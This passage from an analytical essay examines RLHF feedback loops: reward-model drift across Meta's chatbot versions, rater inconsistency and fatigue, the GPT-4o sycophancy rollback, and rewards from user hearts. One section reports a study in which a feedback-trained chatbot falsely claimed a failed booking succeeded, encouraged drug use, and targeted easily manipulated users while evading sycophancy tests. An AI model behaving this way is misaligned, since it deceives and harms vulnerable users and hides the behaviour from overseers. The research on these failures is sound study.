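The most informative evidence about the rounds comes from four reward models, each trained on all the comparisons available by a certain date in 2024. Nie and colleagues tested every model on every batch of comparisons, including batches collected after the model was trained. Each cell gives the percentage of raters' choices that the model predicted correctly, first for static chats and then for interactive ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

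| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October 18 | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November 18 | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December 29 | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

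On static chats, the models correctly predicted 56–62% of the choices in batches they had not trained on, and 72–74% after training on them. On interactive chats, accuracy rose from 50–55% to 61–67%. Training on a new batch did not make the models forget earlier ones. The December model predicted September's static choices slightly better than the September model had.

The table shows that, before each new batch, the existing reward model was poor at predicting which of the newer replies raters would prefer, and its accuracy was close to chance in interactive chats. This appears to be strong evidence for repeated rounds, but the table does not show why the old models did so badly.

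One possibility is that the prompts and replies had changed. Each batch included replies from newer chat models, and in September Meta added image generation, which gave raters something new to judge. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Meta trained two copies of a chat model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth in an A/B test. Meta also treated old comparisons as less useful when training an image-understanding model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it dropped batches that differed too much from what the current model produced.

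Newer replies might also have been closer in quality, which makes choices harder to predict. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices when raters considered one answer significantly better, but 55% when they saw almost no difference. However, closeness cannot explain most of the CharacterFlywheel result, because near-ties would have remained hard to predict after training, and accuracy on each new batch rose by 12 to 17 percentage points.

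The raters may have changed instead, either because Meta's suppliers brought in people with different tastes or because the same people started judging differently. The results on old batches are some evidence against this, because a single reward model would have had trouble fitting both sets of choices if December's raters had reversed September's choices between similar replies. But the reward model takes the whole conversation as input, so it could have fit both if the conversations differed enough to reveal which batch they came from.

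Overfitting would also produce this pattern. A reward model that had memorized particular comparisons, or learned quirks specific to each batch, would do well on every batch so far, because the old batches stayed in the training data, but badly on the next one. For example, Meta produced some of the competing replies by having a model rewrite an answer following experts' instructions. If raters usually liked the rewritten replies, a reward model could learn to recognize their style, which would help little once the instructions changed.

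Nie and colleagues do not say in *CharacterFlywheel* whether they tested each reward model on comparisons held out of its training. They kept training and evaluation conversations separate when they compared chat models, and they may have done the same for the reward models. *Llama 2* reports that Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives some reason to suspect overfitting. Three raters judged each pair of replies, and the researchers split the data into training and test sets before training. Training raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on pairs where all three raters agreed. On labels from one randomly chosen rater, the change ranged from almost nothing to 2.4 points. These gains are much smaller than the 12 to 17 points in the batch table, even though the training and test data came from the same collection. They may be smaller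 because the experiment used fewer comparisons, but the paper does not give the number for either test.

New material and overfitting both fit the results better than a change in raters does, and both may have contributed. Two further tests would help separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | Accuracy on comparisons kept out of training | Choices if December's raters judged September's pairs |
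|---|---|---|
| New prompts and replies | Still above 70% on static chats | Mostly the same as in September |
| Changed raters | Still above 70% on static chats | Often different |
| Overfitting | Back toward 56% | Mostly the same as in September |

The paper reports neither test. It also leaves out how many raters worked on each batch, how many left between batches, and whether anyone judged the same pair twice. Without that information, the table cannot show that anyone's preferences changed.

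The researchers credit their consistent guidelines for the lack of conflict between batches. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group working under changing guidelines.

### Version 12 and the emoji rule

The table below shows the A/B results for the eight versions after the public launch. Parentheses mark changes too small to distinguish from zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, on prompts from internal testers and from users.

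| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | (−0.4%) | (+3.5%) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | (+1.4%) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | November 2024 | (+0.05%) | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
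| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | March 2025 | (+0.4%) | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Some of the gains came from image features rather than feedback. Version 9 first let users request images, and Nie and colleagues attribute its 1.7% gain in breadth to that feature. In version 10, characters began offering images unprompted, which the researchers call the main reason for that version's gain.

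Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and was the only version to reduce depth significantly. The researchers conclude that it overfitted to the reward model, like the policies that Wolf and colleagues trained with simulated raters. Its low win rate on internal prompts is consistent with this. The paper also cites version 12 as a reason for keeping predictions of users' reactions out of reinforcement learning, so version 12's reward may have included them.

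The reward model may instead have been right that raters preferred version 12, while their preferences failed to predict how much users would chat. Meta could have checked by asking raters to compare versions 11 and 12 directly, but the paper reports no such human comparisons after version 7. If the reward model predicted raters' choices wrongly, more comparisons could fix it. But if raters' choices conflicted with the engagement figures, Meta had to decide which to follow, and it judged the version by engagement.

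Afterward, Meta set a guideline that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. According to the paper, versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit. However, version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. Across all eight versions, the correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the change in depth is only about 0.1. The difference between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But one clear failure is not enough to establish a threshold.

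The researchers also thought version 12 used too many emoji, so they adjusted the labeling guidelines and the training data for the next three versions. They report that emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 and then returned to normal. The paper's appendix does not show this pattern. Emoji appeared in 27.8% of version 1's replies, 20.2% of version 10's and 16.7% of version 12's, and the appendix gives no figures for later versions. The chart in the main text may use a different set of prompts, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the effect of the new guidelines is uncertain.

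The emoji probably came from the training prompts as well as from raters. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So Meta also cleaned up the training prompts.

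Raters also had limited power to correct the problem. Meta filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, to stop the reward model from learning superficial habits. The filter also removed the comparisons in which a rater could most clearly have voted against emoji, so Meta itself had to notice the problem and rewrite the rule.

The December batch may have been the first that raters judged under the revised guidelines, since it is dated about a month after version 12's release. If so, the revision caused no visible break. The November reward model predicted December's static choices better than any earlier model had predicted a new batch. Training on December's choices lowered accuracy on October's static chats by only 0.8 points and raised it on September's and November's.

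### Who chose engagement

The rounds helped Meta learn more about what raters already preferred. The clearest evidence comes from direct comparisons before the launch, in which people's preference for Meta's model over OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7. This result does not depend on the reward model, so overfitting in the batch table would not undermine it.

The record includes no repeated judgments from the same people, so it does not show the system following raters who changed their minds. It also does not show feedback changing whose judgment counted. Users' conversations affected which replies raters saw, but Meta and its suppliers chose the raters. Users' behavior also had some influence in the A/B tests, where a fall in engagement could expose a bad version, but only through the quantities Meta had chosen to measure.

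Meta chose the training goal, which Nie and colleagues define as increasing the breadth and depth of engagement. It didn't ask raters or users to evaluate that definition in any of the 15 rounds. Meta also imposed other requirements, including safety checks, and tracked problems such as preachy replies and characters that broke their instructions. Still, raters had to pick the more engaging reply, even if they thought another would be better for the user. In the A/B test, the depth score fell when someone got what they wanted in two messages and left, and rose when someone kept chatting late into the night.

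## Whether raters' judgments stay the same over time

A developer's raters may apply different standards over the years even if the developer keeps the same people, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Meta's published results include no repeated judgments by the same person, so they could not show whether its raters' standards had changed.

A rater's choice can change for at least four reasons. The two answers may be so close that the choice is almost random. The rater may be tired or upset. They may have learned to do the job differently. Or they may have changed their mind about what makes an answer good, perhaps because of the AI models they use. A developer would probably want to ignore changes caused by tiredness or mood and follow a change of mind, but the recorded comparison looks the same in both cases.

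Random inconsistency does the least damage because it doesn't push many raters in the same direction, as the other causes can. Suppose the raters in the earlier 70–30 pool, which prefers A with probability 0.62, pick the answer they like less in 10% of comparisons. The probability that the pool chooses A falls to 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.596. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and even starting odds, the policy then chooses A 98% of the time instead of 99.3%. The errors weaken the preference without reversing it, and their effect stays constant if the error rate does.

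### Asking the same question again

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often people changed their answers to moral questions over up to two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the years of life each patient would gain, their past violent crimes and how much they drank before diagnosis. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the details so that participants would not recognize them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and the results cover only them.

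For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often people departed from their own most common answer. The average rate ranged from about 6% to 20% and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. Random choices would give a rate of 34–38%, so on the hardest pairs people were more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain this, because people who took longer to choose were slightly less consistent.

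These percentages combine changes within a session with changes between days, so they do not separate wavering from lasting change. To look for lasting change, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation between time and agreement was weak (−0.12). Two models fitted to 60 inconsistent answers each would differ even if the person's values had stayed the same. But inconsistency alone would not make the models differ more over time, so the correlation is some evidence of real drift.

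About half the participants based their choices on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should probably disregard the later answers if participants were tired, but prefer them if participants had worked out what mattered. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone which had happened, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

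The changes also made people harder to predict. Preference models trained on each person's answers separately had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Models of the least stable participants also tended to become less accurate as time passed after training, and this decline was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

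These people's feedback began to go out of date within days. But choosing between kidney patients is unfamiliar and difficult, and raters may be steadier when one chatbot answer is plainly better. Two weeks is also too short to show how opinions change over the years that a developer might reuse a dataset.

### What counts as an inconsistent rater

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency in existing AI feedback. In one of its two datasets, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The paper reports that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points.

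Both results depend on how they defined consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

They then divided the raters at the median. The measure compares a person's scores for different prompts, so it does not show whether the person would give the same prompt the same score again.

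Suppose five prompts about computer security range from a question about choosing passwords to a request for help robbing a bank. A rater who scores all five at 90 counts as perfectly consistent on this theme, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 could count as inconsistent, even if they would give exactly the same scores a month later. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave harsher scores, because someone who treats everything on a sensitive subject as dangerous will have a high average and little variation within the theme.

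The two headline figures also need adjusting. The 13-point figure is the gap between the average scores of the pool's two halves. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing one would move the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% seems to combine two tests. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, and the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the raters and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Those 28 prompts are 18.7% of the 150 in PluriHarms. If the figure does combine both tests, filtering out the less consistent raters would have flipped only about 11% of the verdicts. Removing a random half of the raters would presumably have flipped some close verdicts too.

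The same paper has better evidence from PRISM, where some people happened to score almost the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54.

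Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that the person had no real preference in 25 of these 44 cases, often because there was little to judge. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stood out. The neutral answer about Kanye West, for example, could seem balanced or evasive. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations of each case. But PRISM's data collection lasted only a month, so slow changes in people's values are unlikely to explain such large differences.

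### Fatigue and distress

Fatigue and distress are harder to average out than random mistakes, because the same working conditions can affect many raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the effect with a simple formula:

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\,\delta$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that raters prefer answer A under normal conditions, $f$ is the share of judgments they make under strain, and $\delta$ is how much strain changes that probability. If raters normally split evenly, and strain adds 0.15 to their preference for A in 20% of judgments, the recorded preference for A is 0.53. At the same KL coefficient and starting odds, the policy would choose A 77% of the time instead of 50%.

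Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would not remove this shift. It would also add less information than judgments from the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distressed raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and strong validation but delay advice. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

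If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for comforting answers should be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness and close to zero on neutral questions. It should also grow as raters see more disturbing material. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

Outsiders can test finished models for this pattern, but a company may have made its model comforting on purpose. A better test would need the company's records of what each rater saw and when. For example, a company could check whether raters judge helpfulness differently after a week of red-teaming.

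### Learning on the job

Experience can change raters' work even when the instructions stay the same. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition and suspected that experienced workers had moved on to more esoteric conversations as a result. So the questions raters asked the model may have changed along with their judgment.

Training raters can also change how they apply values that stay the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared short sections of play. They could reasonably prefer the section that scored more points, or the one whose moves came closer to the best possible play. A section in which the vehicle collects coins while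 moving away from the goal could score more points than another section even though its moves are further from the best possible play.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, some participants saw each section's points and others saw how far it fell short of the best play. Their choices moved toward the measure they were shown, although nobody had told them to use it. In a second experiment, with 10 people per group, training participants in either measure also changed their choices. Rewording the question had significant effects only in some settings.

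Participants did not always apply what they had learned to a new game. Those trained to count points still did so, but those trained to judge the quality of play chose no differently from an untrained group. The people trained to judge quality also reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect they were tired from learning the harder standard and then a second game.

All participants in each experiment knew the same scoring rules, so the differences came from how they used those rules. A new training course or screen layout could similarly change an existing rater pool's choices, even if the raters' values stayed the same. The experiments do not show how large this effect would be for chatbot answers, which have no agreed scoring rules.

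People may also choose differently because they know they are training an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In five experiments, some participants were told that their choices would train an AI to make offers. They changed their choices to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

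*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which people training an AI rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more money. This suggests that they followed an intuition about fairness instead of calculating what would pay best.

Professional raters nearly always know they are training a model, so this effect may be fairly constant for them. It may still lead them to reward answers they think an AI should give over answers they would want as users. It may also become a habit. When participants from the 2024 study returned and learned their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept choosing as if they still were.

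### When AI changes its own judges

Raters spend their working hours reading output from the models they judge, and this could change which outputs they prefer. Training would then influence the standard used to judge the models, even if the list of raters never changed. In the weighted sum, each group's share $w_g$ would stay the same while its preference $p_g$ changed in response to the policy.

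When raters compared models of different quality in a 2022 test by Bai and colleagues, the gaps between the models were smaller than in an earlier, similar test. The researchers raised a related possibility, that the raters' expectations had changed because they had mostly been working with better models just before the new test. But they put more weight on a change in how the models generated text, and they also mentioned that the rater pool had changed. Their remark is a hypothesis and not evidence that expectations rose.

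Preference comparisons could fail to show a rise in raters' standards. A rater who becomes stricter about all answers would give lower scores out of 100 but might still choose the same answer from each pair. The rater's choices would change if higher expectations altered what they looked for. For example, once every answer is fluent, a rater may start choosing based on accuracy or tone.

Studies of other tasks show that people can pick up an AI's errors. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis, some with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In all three experiments, those with AI help made more errors than those without it, even after the help ended. They repeated the AI's bias even on new images. People could do the task well without help, so they did not copy the AI simply because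 they couldn't judge the images themselves.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that warnings reduce this effect. It also describes clinicians whose decisions changed, apparently unintentionally, after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. A developer might therefore warn raters that a model's answers may be wrong, though a warning is less useful for matters of taste, where there is no error to point out.

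*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI that tailored its advice to the user's context led people to move their rankings closer to its own. The study detected no change in how people evaluated the AI, so asking raters what they think of a model may not reveal its influence on them.

Covert persuasion by a chatbot can have very little effect on political opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

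These participants were using the chatbot rather than rating its answers. The covert chatbot could show its slant only when the subject came up, whereas a developer can give raters dozens of answers about the same subject in a day. Raters also read answers to judge them, which might make them more resistant to the arguments or more attentive to them. Still, the result counts against assuming that ordinary exposure to a slanted model will quickly change people's politics.

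Even a small change could matter if raters are almost evenly divided. If a pool's preference for A falls from 0.52 to 0.51, the model in these examples chooses A 60% of the time instead of 69%. But a 1-point change in support for a policy may not change raters' preferences between answers by 1 point. A developer could measure the effect on those preferences by randomly assigning raters to work with either an old model or a new one for several weeks, then having both groups judge the same pairs of answers.

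Raters can also let an AI choose for them, as some of OpenAI's contractors apparently did before the company fired them. Suppose raters in the 70–30 pool delegate 20% of their judgments to a model that always chooses B. The pool's measured preference for A falls from 0.62 to 0.496, even though the raters' own preferences haven't changed, and the policy chooses A 46% of the time instead of 99.3%. If the raters consult an earlier version of the model they are training, the developer is partly training the model on its own judgments.

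### Repeated test items

To detect any of these changes, a developer needs something that stays the same while the models and prompts change. The simplest option is to have raters judge some of the same pairs again. Each cause of change should produce a somewhat different pattern in the repeated judgments.

| Cause | Likely pattern when raters see the same pairs again |
|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Choices change about equally in both directions, even within a session |
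| Fatigue or distress | Choices shift during long or upsetting sessions and recover after rest |
| Learning on the job | Choices shift early or after new training, then level off |
| Change of view | Choices shift and stay shifted, and raters can explain why |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 judgments would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. For important datasets, they recommend asking the same people to judge 20–30% of the items again after a week or two.

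They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but that is too few to judge one person reliably. A rater who changes 10% of their choices on average could easily change between none and five of 20. Developers can learn much more about the whole pool. Suppose 100 raters each judge 20 pairs again, and every pair contrasts a warm answer with a blunt one. The raters change 200 of their 2,000 choices. If the changes are random, about 100 should go each way. A split of 130 toward warmth and 70 toward bluntness would be strong evidence of drift, as long as the raters' changes were independent.

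Repeated items can miss raters who delegate their judgments to AI, because the AI may choose more consistently than a person would and make the raters appear to have become more reliable. A developer could also include items with agreed answers, such as a pair in which one response contains an obvious falsehood, to catch raters who have stopped reading. But a capable AI would probably judge these items correctly.

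Drift is least likely to show on items with agreed answers. In the kidney study, answers changed least often on the easiest pairs, and a rater pool could keep recognizing obvious falsehoods while its views on tone or politics changed considerably. To detect that change, the developer has to repeat contested items and compare the raters' new choices with their old ones.

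## Live users, public input and the regress objection

By repeating old comparisons, a developer can find out that its raters have changed, but not whether they have changed for the better. To decide that, it needs a standard for judging the change, and feedback might alter the standard as well. This leads to an objection to the idea that feedback alone could keep a model on course:

1. Either at least one choice that shapes the aim of training is a fixed anchor, or feedback can revise all of them.
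2. If a fixed anchor is mistaken, feedback cannot correct it.
3. If feedback can revise every choice, it can also revise the standard that separates improvement from drift. The developer then needs a further standard to judge that revision.
4. Feedback either can or cannot revise the further standard, so the same problem arises again.
5. Therefore, no training procedure can leave everything open to feedback and also guarantee that feedback improves it.

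The conclusion rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular anchor is mistaken or that a developer could not correct one from outside the loop. It also leaves open how badly a system without anchors would go wrong. No major developer appears to run such a system. Developers come closest when they reward a model for its own users' reactions, because the model may change what those users like while it learns to please them.

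### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

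In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new thumbs signal probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed the model's use of memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report a test of the thumbs signal alone.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured it.

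OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, monitored user feedback and other signals over the weekend, and began restoring the previous version the following Monday. Users may have liked individual replies but still disliked the model after a few days, and a thumbs-up records only a user's opinion of one reply.

The forum post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* includes a comment by Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. The GPT-4o case alone does not justify so broad a conclusion, since a thumbs-down can also point to a real mistake. But OpenAI identified the problem using a standard from outside the new reward.

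### A reward for hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a more controlled test from Meta, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. The predicted hearts were part of the reward, whereas Meta used such reactions in training its character chatbots only to help choose replies for them to imitate.

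Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers kept the weights on these scores at 0.7 and 0.3 while varying the weight on hearts. Each version then received at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
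| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts were real but started from a low base. Users put a heart on about one reply in a thousand, so a 28% increase adds roughly 280 hearts per million replies. The interval around the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%.

The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, so the model learned to end conversations itself, sometimes by answering a greeting with a farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

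Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people who enjoy a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, and a model that gets hearts by saying goodbye gives them no new reason to return.

Rewarding hearts also changes whose judgment counts, because each group's share $w_g$ in the weighted sum now depends on how often its members press the button. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who used the chatbot for other purposes had less influence, though nobody had decided that they should.

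Users also rarely put hearts on refusals, even appropriate ones. The researchers tried to filter out the affected data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to correct the bias. Even in the version with the most weight on hearts, the two rewards that users could not change made up 77% of the total weight. The experiment therefore shows the effect of moderate user influence limited by fixed anchors.

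### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, played by language models, to test what happens when users' approval is the whole reward. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the cycle.

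In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it.

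The researchers then made only some of the users easy to exploit. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice.

The usual training objective explains why so few easily led users are enough. It averages the reward over all prompts, but the policy can answer each prompt differently. If a prompt reveals that a user is easily led, the best-scoring answer depends only on how such users react. Their share of the population affects how often the model trains on such prompts, but not which answer scores best. A developer who read 100 random conversations would see about two with these users and might conclude that the model was safe.

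Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after this training. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety data and filtering out bad conversations with a second model. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiment shows that such behavior can develop without anyone intending it, but not how common it would be with real users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general. They also had a language model write hints of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, which probably made those users easier to spot than real vulnerable users.

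### The same raters two years later

Paid raters' judgments can encourage flattery too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back people who had rated models for the PRISM dataset in 2023, and 530 returned in 2025. The researchers had used the 2023 ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model, one that learned from everyone's ratings together and one that also adapted to each person. Participants talked with both versions without knowing which was which, and also with the original model and one that was given a description of the participant.

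They preferred the models trained on ratings. On a 100-point scale, the version trained on pooled ratings scored 4.3 points higher than the original, and the personalized version scored 5.8 points higher. An AI grader found the trained models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Their answers were also longer and more specific.

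Flattery probably explains only a small part of the preference. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a 2.25-point higher rating, and each extra point of specificity with a 4.88-point higher rating. If these associations are causal, the added sycophancy raised ratings by about 1 point and the added specificity by about 2. Feedback had both improved the answers and made them more flattering, and a developer who looked only at the ratings could not have separated the two effects.

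When either the person or the model became more sycophantic, the other tended to become more so in the next message. The effects were small, and about 90% of the people's messages received the lowest possible sycophancy score.

The study also offers some reassuring evidence that a few years of heavy use will not leave people with entirely new standards for AI. The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32% over the two years. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, though, and they may not notice gradual changes in how they judge particular answers.

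### Asking the public about the rules

A developer could avoid relying on momentary reactions by asking the public to help revise the rules. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, a joint project with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. The project produced the 75 principles from American adults that Sana and colleagues later used to judge their models. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles but kept control of the constitution for its commercial models. In 2024 it said it had added one of the project's principles, about respect for disability rights, to that constitution.

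OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise held that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

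OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with AI, and sent them through internal review. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the changes included guidelines on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, says OpenAI did not adopt proposals about politically tailored content and erotica.

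The public had influence in both cases, but the companies made the decisions, so the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution remained fixed anchors. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it acknowledged that a partly automated process might not seem legitimate enough.

The 80% figure also depends on OpenAI's choices. The company selected the prompts, and the AI model that applied the Model Spec was itself trained on human preference data. Another model might have produced a different figure.

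*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, shows how combining people's views can remove a conflict between them. It presents criteria that the same participants had rated or written for individual prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it omits both of these. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

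The number of participants matters most for small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, so such a group could include 5 million of them.

### Fixed choices as concealed authority

These exercises support the complaint that fixed anchors conceal who is in charge. When a company says human feedback shaped its model, a user who dislikes the model's politics may blame public opinion, even though the cause may be an instruction, a recruitment rule or a base model the company chose. The company can avoid defending its own decision by presenting the result as other people's preference.

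The complaint is strongest when a company hides these choices, and disclosing them would partly answer it. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so outsiders can check how the company interpreted them, but they cannot overrule its interpretation.

Giving feedback more influence would not necessarily reduce the company's power. Meta's users affected the reward by reacting with hearts, but Meta decided to count hearts instead of, say, asking people a week later whether the chatbot had helped them. If a system appeared to follow its users completely, the developer's authority could be even harder to notice, because fewer people would think to ask who had chosen the signal.

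### Fixed choices as a safeguard

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of why some standard may need to stay outside the loop. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see them.

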